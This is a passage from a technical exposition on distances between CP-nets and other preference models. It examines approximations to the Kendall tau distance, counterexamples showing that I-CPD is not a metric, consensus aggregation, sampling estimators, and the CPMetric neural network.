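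In R, for example, the row b ≻ b' decides all four pairs that differ in B, whatever the values of A. The same holds whenever each successor's preference reverses when the parent changes and the successors don't depend on each other. To get from the outcome with the better parent value to the other, we can flip each successor that needs to change either before or after the parent, whichever makes it a worsening flip. If a successor's preference doesn't reverse, some of the counted pairs may be incomparable.

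The printed formula divides the total by the sum of 2^(n-1-k+s) over the features, which counts one row per feature. But a feature has 2^k rows, and all of them may differ. If we compare R with its reverse, B's row adds 4 and each of A's two rows adds 1, for a total of 6. The printed divisor is 4 + 1 = 5, so the distance is 1.2, although the paper's distances are supposed to be between 0 and 1.

The printed divisor also gives the wrong distance between R and T, the net in which A and B exchange roles. They induce complete rankings that agree on three of the six pairs, but the printed formula gives a distance of 1, the value meant for exact opposites. Summing over rows instead of features corrects both results. The distance is then 1 between R and its reverse, and 1/2 between R and T, the same as their normalised KTD.

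Loreggia and colleagues state as a theorem that I-CPD is a metric. They omit the proof for lack of space and say that it resembles the one for O-CPD. However, P, Q and R are a counterexample to the theorem.

| Pair of nets | Total weight of differing rows | I-CPD as printed | I-CPD with the sum over rows | Normalised KTD, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| R and Q | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
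| P and Q | 2 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

The distance from P to Q through R is 2/5 with the printed formula and 1/3 with the corrected one. Both are less than the direct distance of 1/2, so the triangle inequality fails either way. The proof for O-CPD does not apply to I-CPD because it relies on O-CPD being a Kendall tau distance between two complete rankings, and I-CPD uses no such rankings.

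The triangle inequality fails because the weights and the divisor depend on which two nets we compare. When R is one of them, B has a successor, so it counts for more. When we compare P with Q, there are no arrows, so the two features count equally. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's position weights fail the triangle inequality for a similar reason.

Dropping the divisor does not help. Consider three nets with three features:

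- U: a ≻ a' and c ≻ c'; b ≻ b' given a, and b' ≻ b given a'.
- V: a ≻ a', b ≻ b' and c ≻ c'.
- W: a' ≻ a and b ≻ b'; c ≻ c' given a, and c' ≻ c given a'.

The differing rows have a total weight of 2 for U and V, 10 for V and W, and 20 for U and W. Feature A's row weighs 8 between V and W, where A has one successor, and 16 between U and W, where it has two.

A retailer grouping customers by I-CPD can restore the triangle inequality by using one set of weights for the whole group. For example, it could count each feature's successors across all customers' nets at once and use those counts in every comparison. For P, Q and R, this gives 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. But in a large and varied group, almost every feature may depend on almost every other for at least one customer, which would make the weights nearly equal.

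I-CPD isn't a metric, but it can be useful as an estimate of KTD. *CPMetric* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) calls it the best existing approximation and uses it as the baseline for a neural network.

### Counting swap pairs alone

The simplest fixed weights are equal ones. The *swap-pair distance* counts the swap pairs on which two nets disagree, so each differing row adds exactly 2^(n-1-k). Dividing by the total number of swap pairs, n × 2^(n-1), gives a distance between 0 and 1. This normalised distance is 1/4 between P and R, 1/4 between R and Q, and 1/2 between P and Q. For these three pairs, it equals the normalised KTD.

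This distance is a metric on acyclic nets, whether or not they share a feature order. An acyclic net with complete tables ranks every swap pair, so we can write it as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per pair. The distance is the number of places where two strings differ, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It is zero only if the nets agree on every swap pair, in which case they induce the same ordering.

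O-CPD and I-CPD are weighted versions of the same count. O-CPD multiplies each disagreement by 2^f, and I-CPD multiplies it by 2^s. Of the two, only O-CPD is a metric, because its factor is fixed once the group has a shared order.

Ali, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregating Preferences Represented by Conditional Preference Networks*, proposed counting only swap pairs when combining several people's nets into one. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, give two reasons for ignoring all other pairs, neither of which applies to swap pairs. Finding out how a net ranks an arbitrary pair is NP-hard, and the net may not rank the pair at all, in which case it isn't obvious what disagreement means.

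But swap pairs make up a smaller share of all pairs as the number of features grows. With three features they are 12 of 28 pairs, and with ten they are 5,120 of 523,776, or about 1%. The distance also gives every feature the same influence, regardless of how many other preferences depend on it.

*Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, by Alkhiri and Mouhoub, applies a similar count to CP-nets with constraints that rule out some outcomes. Its main measure is the share of swap pairs that two nets order the same way, so it is 1 for identical nets and 0 for opposite ones, although the paper also calls it a distance. In the paper's example, two diners agree about the main course and the side dish but differ on two of the four rows for drinks. The paper's algorithm gives 10/12, but the example reports 2/12, which is the share of disagreement. The measure requires both nets to have the same arrows and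 constraints, and it still counts swap pairs that the constraints rule out. Suppose beef with salad is the only food available, and two diners disagree only about which wine goes with it. Their similarity is 11/12, even though they disagree on the only choice they have left. A second measure compares only the best feasible outcomes, and finding those is NP-hard.

### How far the approximations can be from KTD

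O-CPD and KTD treat a pair of outcomes in the same way if both nets rank it. Differences arise only from the other pairs:

- If neither net ranks the pair, KTD adds 0 and O-CPD adds 0 or 1.
- If only one net ranks it, KTD adds p and O-CPD adds 0 or 1.

Before any normalisation, O-CPD can therefore be too low by at most p for each one-sided pair, and too high by at most 1 - p for each one-sided pair and 1 for each pair that neither net ranks. P and Q have two one-sided pairs and no pairs that both leave unranked, so with p = 0.5 the count can be off by at most 1 in either direction. Both extremes occur, since KTD is 3 and O-CPD counts 4 pairs with A first and 2 with B first.

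To turn this into a bound for all nets with n features, Loreggia and colleagues look for the largest number of incomparable pairs a net can have. They conclude that nets without arrows have the most. Their argument uses the length of the longest chain in the ordering, but there is a more direct proof.

Take any acyclic net and remove a feature X on which no other feature depends. Suppose the remaining net ranks u above v. The full net then ranks at least three pairs made from u and v. Two of them keep X the same in both outcomes. The third puts u with its better value of X above v with the other value. The full net also ranks the 2^(n-1) pairs that differ only in X. So if the smaller net ranks N pairs, the full net ranks at least 3N + 2^(n-1). Repeating the argument feature by feature shows that every acyclic net ranks at least 3^n - 2^n pairs, and a net without arrows ranks exactly that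 many. The largest possible number of incomparable pairs is therefore

2^(n-1)(2^n - 1) - (3^n - 2^n).

| Binary features | Pairs of outcomes | Incomparable without arrows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| 4 | 120 | 55 | 46% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 465,751 | 89% |

The formula printed in the paper appears to give 15 for three features and 157 for four, and 157 is more than the total number of pairs. The error seems to be a single wrong symbol. For an outcome with i worse values, the formula counts the incomparable outcomes that have more worse values. Each of these improves some of the i values and worsens a larger number of the remaining n - i. The printed formula chooses the values to worsen from n - 1 features instead of n - i. With that correction, it gives 9 for three features and 55 for four.

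Even the correct number gives only a weak guarantee. Two nets may leave different pairs unranked, as P and Q do, so up to twice as many pairs can cause errors as are incomparable in one net. With ten features and no arrows, these could be all the pairs except those that both nets rank. In some cases the bound is also far from typical errors. Two identical nets without arrows share the largest possible number of incomparable pairs, yet O-CPD and KTD are both zero. Loreggia and colleagues themselves call their bounds very loose.

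The bound also applies to raw counts, but the published distances divide those counts by different numbers. KTD divides by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, and O-CPD divides by the total number of pairs. The next table shows the combined effect for two nets with ten features and no arrows. Any order of the features is consistent with such nets, so O-CPD can take a range of values.

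| Features with opposite preferences | KTD, p = 0.5 | I-CPD and swap-pair distance | O-CPD, depending on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.001 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.999 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of O-CPD over all orders equals I-CPD here because each feature is equally likely to occupy each position. KTD is closer to one half than I-CPD is because it includes many one-sided pairs. With one opposite feature, 512 pairs are in opposite order, 38,342 are one-sided, and 38,342 agree. Much of the gap between KTD and I-CPD therefore depends on the choice of p.

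Nets without arrows are the hardest case for O-CPD, and Loreggia and colleagues report much smaller average errors on random nets. Chains of dependence show a different weakness. Wicker's *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets* (2006) gives an example with the same structure as the dinner net, in which the soup depends on the main course and the wine depends on the soup. It compares one person's net with three others, each of which reverses every row of one table.

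| Reversed table | KTD, p = 0.5 | O-CPD | I-CPD, sum over rows | Swap-pair distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main course | 15/28 = 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Soup | 9/28 = 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Wine | 5/28 = 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The arrows allow only one feature order, and O-CPD follows KTD closely. The swap-pair distance is the same in all three cases because each reversal affects 4 of the 12 swap pairs. I-CPD gives the same distance for a disagreement about the main course as for one about the soup, since each has one direct successor. It does not include the wine's indirect dependence on the main course.

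This also contradicts the claim by Loreggia and colleagues that I-CPD's errors come only from incomparable pairs. When the main-course preference is reversed, each net leaves just one pair unranked, and the two nets order 14 pairs in opposite ways. I-CPD counts 8 of these pairs and misses the 6 that also differ in the wine.

Wicker wanted to match users of online social networks. Wicker and Doyle (2007) published the work as a short conference paper under the same title. The distance is Bogart's extension of Kemeny and Snell's, which is twice KTD with p = 0.5. Computing it requires the complete induced orderings. The method can also compare nets that cover different features, by repeating a net's ordering once for every combination of the missing features' values and leaving the copies incomparable with each other.

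To avoid writing out the orderings, Wicker also sketched a distance computed directly from the nets, which adds 1 for each added feature, added arrow or reversed row. In the dinner example, it would give 1 for the main course and 2 each for the soup and the wine, because the main course has only one row. The net farthest away by KTD would therefore be the closest by this distance. Wicker recognised that important features need larger weights, but left both the weights and a proof to future work.

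### Finding a consensus

A group may want a single CP-net that is as close as possible to its members' nets. With the swap-pair distance, the group can choose each feature's table separately, because only that table determines how a net ranks the feature's swap pairs. The best choice for each swap pair is the majority's preference.

Suppose three friends are choosing wine. One prefers red exactly when the main course is meat, another exactly when the soup is vegetable, and the third exactly when they eat indoors. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, so there are eight swap pairs that differ only in the wine. The friends agree on two of them and split two to one on the other six, so the majority's table has 6 disagreements in total with the three friends. The table needs eight rows because each of the three conditions can change the majority's preference.

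This table can grow exponentially with the number of people. If each of 19 people has a choice of wine that depends on a different feature, their tables have 38 rows in total, and the majority's table has 2^19 = 524,288. Ali, Hamilton and colleagues proved that the best consensus can be exponentially larger than the nets it combines, so no polynomial-time method can always write it out. Ali, Yang and Zilles add that this difficulty comes from the number of people, not the number of features. For a fixed number of people, computing the majority's table takes time proportional to the size of the input.

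An alternative that takes little computation is to adopt, for each feature, the member's table with the fewest total disagreements. By the triangle inequality, this total is at most twice the smallest possible. Ali, Yang and Zilles instead find the best table for each member's set of parents and keep the best of these. Their method never does worse, and in some cases it finds an optimal table when the simpler method's total is nearly twice the minimum.

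The simpler method has a better guarantee when nobody's preference for a feature depends on more than one other feature. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's total is then at most 4/3 of the smallest possible total. The proof relies on two such tables with different parents disagreeing on exactly half of the swap pairs. The example of the three friends reaches this limit, because any one friend's table disagrees with each of the other two on four swap pairs, giving a total of 8 when the smallest possible is 6. It is still unknown whether an efficient method can guarantee 4/3 for all nets.

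If the members don't share a feature order, settling each table separately can produce a net with a loop, because one member's table may make A depend on B while another's makes B depend on A. Such a net may even rank an outcome above itself. The swap-pair distance doesn't detect this because it is computed one feature at a time.

With a shared order there can be no loop, and the majority's tables also minimise the total O-CPD, because O-CPD gives all swap pairs of a feature the same fixed weight. Loreggia and colleagues use this to justify a known voting method, in which the group votes on the features one at a time in the shared order and each member follows the row that matches the values already chosen. They prove that this method elects the best outcome of the net with the smallest total O-CPD to the members' nets. Each member consults only one row per feature, so the 19 wine drinkers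 can find that outcome without writing out the 524,288 rows.

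## Estimating the distance from sampled pairs or with a trained network

O-CPD, I-CPD and the swap-pair distance replace KTD with different quantities, so more computing time does not bring them closer to KTD. Random sampling estimates KTD itself, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. A neural network trained on exact distances also estimates KTD, but its error on a new pair of models has no guaranteed bound.

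### Sampling pairs of outcomes

When two models rank every pair, the normalised Kendall tau distance is the probability that they disagree on a random pair. To estimate it, we draw m pairs at random and compute the share on which the models disagree. With binary features, we can draw a pair by tossing a coin for each feature of both outcomes, and drawing again if the outcomes are identical.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of pairs needed. If d is the true distance and d̂ the estimate from m independent draws, then

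P(|d̂ - d| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(-2mε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). Keeping the error to at most 0.01 therefore requires 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,450 pairs.

| Largest error, with 95% confidence | Pairs to draw |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The formula does not depend on the number of outcomes, so the same 18,445 pairs are enough for 10 features or for 50. It also holds if a pair can contribute p instead of 0 or 1, because it only requires each contribution to be between 0 and 1.

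Sampling works well for any model that compares two outcomes quickly. To compare two outcomes, an LP-tree needs at most one step per feature, and a utility function needs two evaluations. The tree can be large, because each comparison follows a single path from the root.

A retailer can also use the same sample for all its customers. It draws the pairs once, records each customer's preference on every pair, and compares the records. It needs about 84,000 pairs for all 499,500 estimated distances between a thousand customers to be within 0.01 of the true distances with 95% confidence. This is less than five times as many as it needs for a single distance. Recording the preferences takes 84 million comparisons, which a computer can do in minutes. Computing the exact distances would take about 87 days on one machine, at the 15 seconds that LpDis took on average for trees with 20 features. Estimates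 from a shared sample also satisfy the triangle inequality, because each one counts the places where two fixed records differ. They can violate it if the retailer draws a new sample for every pair of customers.

Ha and Haddawy (1998), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, call the chance that two orderings disagree on a random pair the *probabilistic distance*. They count it as a full disagreement (p = 1) when one person ranks a pair and the other ties it. They prefer this measure to the footrule partly because it extends to choices with uncertain results.

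Ha and Haddawy (2003), in *Similarity of personal preferences*, work out an example with lotteries over three outcomes. One person gives the outcomes utilities of 0, α and 1, another gives them 0, β and 1, and each prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The two people rank the outcomes identically whenever α and β are strictly between 0 and 1, but they disagree on a share |α - β|/3 of all pairs of lotteries. For α = 2/3 and β = 1/2, the share is 1/18. The 1998 paper gives 1/9 for the same case, twice the correct value.

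The sample size stays the same even though there are infinitely many lotteries. To draw a random lottery over n outcomes, Ha and Haddawy draw n - 1 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. The probabilities are the gaps between neighbouring numbers, along with the gap from 0 to the smallest number and the gap from the largest number to 1.

### Small distances

An error of 0.01 matters little if the distance is 0.4, but it makes the estimate useless if the distance is 0.001. At that distance, 18,445 draws contain about 18 disagreements on average, and chance can easily change the count by 8 in either direction. Estimating a small distance d to within 10% of its value takes roughly 384/d draws, or 384,000 for d = 0.001.

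Such distances occur in practice. If two LP-trees rank 20 features in the same order of importance and differ only in the preference over the last one, they disagree on one pair in 1,048,575, so a sample of 18,445 pairs has a 98% chance of containing no disagreement. An estimate of zero therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the distance between two models is below about 0.00016, and the models may still differ.

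For LP-trees, sampling separately for each node of one tree solves part of this problem. At each node, we sample pairs that the node decides, find the share on which the other tree disagrees, and weight that share by the number of pairs the node decides. In the example, the trees disagree on every pair that the last node decides, so even a few samples there reveal the difference.

### Why CP-nets are harder to sample

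For two CP-nets, each sampled pair of outcomes requires dominance tests, which may take exponential time. One test per net is enough, because a linear extension of the net, such as the ranking behind O-CPD, shows which outcome could rank higher. The test then only has to check whether a chain of worsening flips leads from that outcome to the other.

Allen and colleagues propose dominance tests that stop searching at a fixed depth. The preference is certain if a test finds a chain, but if it finds none, the net may still rank the pair through a longer chain. Treating these pairs as unranked biases the estimate. More draws do not remove this bias, and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for it.

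Even when pairs are easy to compare, most of the sampled pairs can be wasted because the nets don't rank them. A net with 20 independent binary features ranks only 0.63% of all pairs. The two such nets from earlier that have opposite preferences on 5 features have an exact KTD of about 3 billion for p = 0.5. This is 0.55% of the number of pairs, so if the distance is expressed as a fraction of all pairs, an estimator that always returned zero would be within 0.01 of the correct value.

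The distance is 0.47 when normalised by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, and an error of 0.01 would be acceptable. But at least one net ranks only 1.18% of random pairs, so finding 18,445 such pairs takes about 1.56 million draws.

These nets have no arrows, so each test is trivial and a computer finishes the draws in seconds. We can also draw directly from the pairs that one net ranks. For each feature, we choose with equal probability whether both outcomes have the better value, both have the worse value, or only the higher-ranked outcome has the better value, and we draw again if the outcomes are identical. Nets with arrows rank more pairs, so we waste fewer draws, but each test may require a long search. There is also no equally simple way to draw uniformly from the pairs that such a net ranks.

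### Sampling swap pairs

Swap pairs avoid both problems because, as Ali and colleagues note, the order of each pair depends on a single table. We pick a random feature and random values for all the others, look up one row in each net, and record whether the rows differ. With 18,445 draws, the share of draws in which they differ is within 0.01 of the normalised swap-pair distance with 95% confidence.

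For small tables, adding up the differing rows gives this distance exactly, so sampling is useful mainly when the combined tables are large. If a feature has 15 parents in one net and 15 different ones in the other, each table has 32,768 rows, but the combined table has more than a billion. Each draw still uses only one row from each original table. Sampling also works when a short logical expression replaces a table too long to write out.

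However, a larger sample reduces only the error in estimating the swap-pair distance, not the gap between that distance and KTD. For the two nets with 20 features, the estimate converges to 0.25 as the sample grows, while the normalised KTD is 0.47.

Pair sampling can also estimate O-CPD. It has the same advantage when the combined tables are too large to write out, because each comparison needs only one row from each net.

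### Sampling complete rankings

When pairs are unranked only because information is missing, the average distance over linear extensions is more appropriate than KTD. Ha and Haddawy extend their probabilistic distance to partial orders this way, and consider it desirable that two people who gave the same incomplete answers have a positive distance between them.

Computing the average exactly is hard in general, but we can estimate it:

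1. Draw a random linear extension of each partial order.
2. Compute the normalised Kendall tau distance between the two extensions.
3. Repeat k times and take the mean.

Each repetition compares complete rankings, so it uses every pair of outcomes instead of just one. Ha and Haddawy derive the number of repetitions needed from Chebyshev's inequality. If τ is at least the variance of the individual distances divided by their squared mean, then k = 4cτ/δ² repetitions put the estimate within a factor of 1 + δ of the true average with probability at least 1 - 1/c.

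If we know nothing about two people's taste in 50 films, τ is about 0.0095. Under the bound, a relative error of at most 10% with 95% confidence then takes 77 repetitions. But τ can be very large if the average is close to zero, so small distances remain difficult to estimate.

#### Drawing a random extension

The remaining problem is to draw linear extensions with equal probability. Ha and Haddawy use a *Markov chain*, a process whose next random step depends only on its current state. This one, by Russ Bubley and Martin Dyer, starts from any linear extension of n outcomes and repeats the following step:

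1. Toss a coin, and do nothing if it lands heads.
2. Otherwise choose a position i from 1 to n - 1 with probability 6i(n - i)/(n³ - n), which favours the middle of the list.
3. Swap the outcomes at positions i and i + 1 if the partial order leaves them incomparable.

A swap and its reversal are equally likely, so in the long run the chain spends equal time at every extension. The earlier partial order, with x above y, has the extensions xyz, xzy and zxy. If the chain starts at xyz, the probabilities that it is at each of these are 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625 after two steps, and 0.361, 0.333 and 0.305 after ten.

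The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the probabilities are close to equal from any starting point. According to the survey *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016), earlier work on a similar chain proved a bound of order n⁵ log n for a fixed accuracy, and Bubley and Dyer reduced this to n³ log n. In *Mixing times of lozenge tiling and card shuffling Markov chains*, Wilson showed that choosing every position with equal probability works almost as well, with a bound of about (4/π²)n³ ln n steps.

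These chains produce only approximately uniform samples. Huber (2025), in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits*, gives a method that produces an exactly uniform sample in 2.75n³ ln n operations on average.

In a preprint, *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, Wang (2026) claims a much larger improvement. Each step of this chain chooses two positions and moves the outcome at one towards the other by swapping it with each neighbour in turn. If the moving outcome meets one that it isn't allowed to pass, it stops there and the other outcome continues in its place. Wang's proof bounds the mixing time at order n log n steps. Each step takes up to n - 1 swaps, so the total is at most of order n² log n swaps.

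The next table gives the approximate work for one extension, using the main terms of Wilson's and Huber's bounds, and Wang's bound for an accuracy of 0.01. The operations are not identical, so only large differences matter.

| Method | 50 outcomes | 1,024 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's bound | 200,000 | 3 billion |
| Huber | 1.3 million | 20 billion |
| Wang | 11,000 | 6 million |

Any of these methods is fast enough for a catalogue of 50 films, but a CP-net with ten binary features already has 1,024 outcomes. The chains can still avoid dominance tests, because two neighbours in a linear extension are comparable only if they form a swap pair, meaning that they differ in exactly one feature. A longer sequence of flips would pass through another outcome, which would have to lie between them in the list. A program can therefore swap two neighbours whenever they differ in more than one feature.

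But every extension lists all outcomes. At 20 features, even Wang's bound allows about 9 trillion swaps for a single extension, more than the number of pairs. Given enough memory, computing KTD exactly with the tables of bits described earlier would be faster.

#### Where sampling extensions is unnecessary

Nguyen and Haddawy used this distance in a film recommender called DIVA, described in *The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor*. Its users sort films into those they like, find acceptable or dislike. DIVA uses Bubley and Dyer's chain to estimate the distance from a new user to every earlier one, and finds the closest match. It then completes the new user's ranking with the sampled extension closest to that match. To save time, it compares only the top 100 films in each pair of partial orders. Ha and Haddawy report that, in tests on a public database of film ratings, DIVA made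 better recommendations than a standard method based on correlations between ratings.

For preferences of this simple form, the average distance has an exact formula that depends only on the probability, for each person and each pair of films, that a random extension ranks the first film higher. If that probability is q for one person and r for the other, the pair adds q(1 - r) + r(1 - q) to the distance. The probability is 0 or 1 for two films in different groups, and 1/2 for two films in the same group or two that the user has not sorted. If a user has sorted 30 films and likes 10 of them, an unsorted film ranks above any given liked film with probability 11/62, or about 0.18. DIVA would not need to generate thousands of extensions to find the closest match, though it would still need one to complete the new user's ranking.

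The formula is useful for general partial orders too. We can estimate each person's table of probabilities from one set of sampled extensions, then use it in every comparison that involves that person. A thousand customers require a thousand sets of extensions instead of 499,500, one for each pair.

#### What the average means

Ha and Haddawy treat all linear extensions as equally likely to add as little information as possible, but they point out that people's answers are not a random selection. People tend to watch, and therefore rate, films they expect to like. If someone has ranked ten favourites and nothing else, a random extension puts each unranked film above all ten with probability 1/11, which is probably too high.

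The sampler also estimates a slightly different quantity from the one defined in 2003, because the chain generates only complete rankings, while the 2003 definition also averages over extensions with ties. For example, if we know nothing about two people's preferences between two films, the average distance is 2/3 with ties and 1/2 without them.

Ha and Haddawy's 1998 paper also proposes an interval from the smallest to the largest distance between extensions, and suggests estimating its ends from the smallest and largest distances in a large random sample. The estimated interval can be far too narrow. For example, if we compare a complete ranking of 50 films with the preferences of a person about whom we know nothing, the normalised distance could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but a thousand random extensions would typically give values between about 0.34 and 0.66. Extensions near the true extremes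 are far too rare to appear in the sample.

In the same paper, Ha and Haddawy also propose computing each outcome's average position over all extensions and taking the footrule between these averages. They call this a metric on partial orders, but two different orders can be at distance zero. Suppose one person prefers a to b and c to d, while another prefers a to d and c to b. In both cases, a and c have an average position of 5/3, and b and d have one of 10/3.

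Utility functions can be incomplete in the same way. Ha and Haddawy used data from 38 students who had each answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. Ha and Haddawy estimated the distances between students by taking random walks through the utility functions that fitted each student's answers. For 35 of the 38, no utility function fitted all the answers, so they added each student's answers one at a time in random order, for as long as some function still fitted. The distances depend partly on which answers they kept.

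### Training a network on exact distances

Estimating KTD itself from sampled pairs still requires the dominance test. Loreggia and colleagues instead trained a neural network, CPMetric, to estimate the normalised KTD from the written form of two CP-nets. The network is given the exact distances during training, but never the induced orderings.

#### The input

CPMetric receives two matrices for each net. One is the *normalised Laplacian* of the graph of arrows. In its standard form it has ones on the diagonal and a negative entry for each arrow, which is smaller in size when the features at its ends have many arrows. The other is a full preference table, with a row for each feature and a column for every combination of values of all the other features, not just the parents. For the net R, in which b ≻ b' always holds and the preference over A depends on B, the full table is:

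| Feature | Other feature has its unprimed value | Other feature has its primed value |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | a' |
| B | b | b |

With m features, the table has m × 2^(m-1) cells, one for each swap pair. The swap-pair distance is therefore the number of cells in which two tables differ. I-CPD weights those differences, and the network can learn more complicated ways to combine them. The table also determines the arrows, so the Laplacian adds no information, although it may make the net's structure easier to learn.

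The table's size limits the method. It has 448 cells for 7 features, 5,120 for 10 and 10,485,760 for 20. The original 20-feature net can have only 75 rows, so using the table loses much of the advantage of a compact model.

#### The network and its training

CPMetric is a *siamese network*, which means it processes both nets with the same encoder. The encoder turns each net into a shorter list of numbers. Further layers take the two lists side by side and estimate the distance. One version chooses among ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, and another returns a single number.

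Before the main training, Loreggia and colleagues trained the encoders as part of an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They then transferred the weights to CPMetric. They tried both a separate autoencoder for each of the two matrices and a single one for both. This stage needs no distances, so in principle it could use CP-nets too large for an exact KTD calculation.

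The main training does need exact distances. For each size from three to seven features, Loreggia and colleagues generated a thousand nets with Allen and colleagues' uniform random generator. They used 900 for training and computed KTD for all 404,550 pairs of these. They report 800,000 training samples for four or more features, which suggests that each pair appears in both orders.

Exact labels are also feasible for nets with more than seven features. With tables of bits, an ordinary computer could label this many pairs of ten-feature nets in minutes, but at 20 features the same number of labels would require checking about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairs of outcomes. The network can therefore save time when there are many distances to compute between small nets, but for large nets there are no exact examples to train it on. Loreggia and colleagues hope that encoders trained on small nets will help with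 larger ones, and leave this to future work. Both matrices change size with the number of features, so the input would have to be adapted in some way.

The training distances also cluster around the middle of the range, because very similar and nearly opposite nets are rare in a random sample. Loreggia and colleagues tried to balance the training data by discarding some of the common cases, but this made the results worse. Small distances are probably a weak point, as with pair sampling, and they matter most to a retailer looking for each customer's nearest neighbour.

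Anyone who rebuilds CPMetric will need to change some details of the published description:

- Loreggia and colleagues specify a softmax function for the version that returns a single number, but the softmax of one number is always 1. Presumably they used another function.
- They describe the normalised distance as KTD divided by the number of outcomes. For R and its reverse this gives 6/4, although the labels are supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks gives 1.
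- They list the features in an order in which parents come first. If each net used its own order, R would have the same input as T, the net in which A and B exchange roles, although their normalised distance is 1/2. Both nets need to list the features in one common order.

#### The output is not a metric

CPMetric's design does not guarantee that its estimates form a metric. Swapping the two nets may change the estimate, two identical nets may get a positive distance, and the triangle inequality may fail. The version with ten intervals also cannot distinguish identical nets from nets that are 0.05 apart.

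Averaging the results for both input orders would restore symmetry. A more thorough change would drop the final layers and measure the distance between the two encoded lists directly, for example by summing the absolute differences between their entries. This would guarantee symmetry, the triangle inequality and a distance of zero between identical nets, though different nets might also be at distance zero. The retailer would then need to encode each customer's net only once. KTD with p = 0.5 already has this form before normalisation, because it is half the size of the symmetric difference between two sets of statements. The lists of zeros and ones that represent those sets are exponentially long, and how well short lists can replace them is an open question.

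CPMetric seems to have had no direct successor. Later work on comparing CP-nets, such as that of Alkhiri and Mouhoub, calculates similarity from the tables without training a network. Loreggia and colleagues suggest extending their method to LP-trees. That would make the method easier to test on large models, because LpDis can compute exact distances between compact trees with 50 features, far more than in the largest CP-nets for which anyone could produce training labels.

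## Testing an approximation against the exact distance

We can test an approximation of KTD by comparing it with KTD itself on nets small enough for an exact calculation. With two binary features, we can check every case by hand, because there are only 12 acyclic nets: four without arrows, four in which B depends on A, and four in which A depends on B. The examples below use these nets. We compute KTD with p = 0.5 and divide the result by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks. For I-CPD, we use the corrected divisor.

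### Five checks

We know in advance that every net is at distance 0 from itself and 1 from its reverse. I-CPD with the printed divisor gets the second distance wrong for R, which it puts at 1.2 from its reverse. The corrected version gets both distances right for all 12 nets.

The next step is to test the conditions for a metric. Swapping the two nets tests symmetry, and random triples of nets test the triangle inequality. I-CPD is symmetric, but the triangle inequality fails for 72 of the 220 possible triples of two-feature nets, so ten random triples would have about a 98% chance of including a failure. A sample without failures would not prove that a distance is a metric.

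The third check compares the values themselves. The 12 nets form 66 pairs:

| KTD | I-CPD | Pairs of nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/6 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 5/6 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The average absolute error is 0.04. Someone who ignored the nets and always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.19 on average.

Many uses only require knowing which of two nets is nearer to a third. The 12 nets allow 660 such comparisons, and I-CPD gets all of them right despite sizeable errors in the distances themselves. It underestimates some small distances and overestimates some large ones, which stretches the scale but keeps the values in the same order.

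Accuracy at distances near 0 and 1 needs a separate check. In the table, the largest relative error occurs at the smallest distance, where I-CPD is a third too low. An average over all pairs hides this error. Random pairs of larger nets are rarely that close, so a tester has to construct close pairs, for instance by pairing a net with a copy that has one or two rows reversed. Reversing every row of one net in such a pair gives a pair whose distance is close to 1.

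### The 2018 experiment

In 2018, Loreggia and colleagues tested O-CPD and I-CPD on 1,000 random nets of each size from two to nine features. They limited each feature to five parents in nets with more than six features, and set no limit in smaller nets.

With nine features, computing KTD took about 33 seconds for one pair of nets, while each approximation took about 27 milliseconds, making it roughly 1,200 times faster. Part of this difference comes from using a slow method to compute KTD exactly. Nine features give only 512 outcomes, so the tables of bits described earlier need 2,304 merges of short rows for each net, which should take milliseconds. The approximations save more time on larger nets, but the experiment doesn't measure their accuracy on those nets.

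For nets that share a feature order, O-CPD was wrong about which of two nets was closer to a third net in about 9% of triples, and I-CPD in about 13%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both measures' error rates stayed fairly stable as the nets grew.

Loreggia and colleagues also tried two simpler measures, the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity between lists that record whether each row is the same in both nets. For a given number of rows, both measures depend only on how many rows differ. O-CPD and I-CPD did better, so weighting rows differently helps. The swap-pair distance also weights rows differently, but it was not a baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the additional factors in O-CPD and I-CPD.

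If two nets are equally far from the third by KTD, the printed error-counting rule can still record an error when the approximation puts one of them nearer. This matters mainly for the smallest nets, where ties are common.

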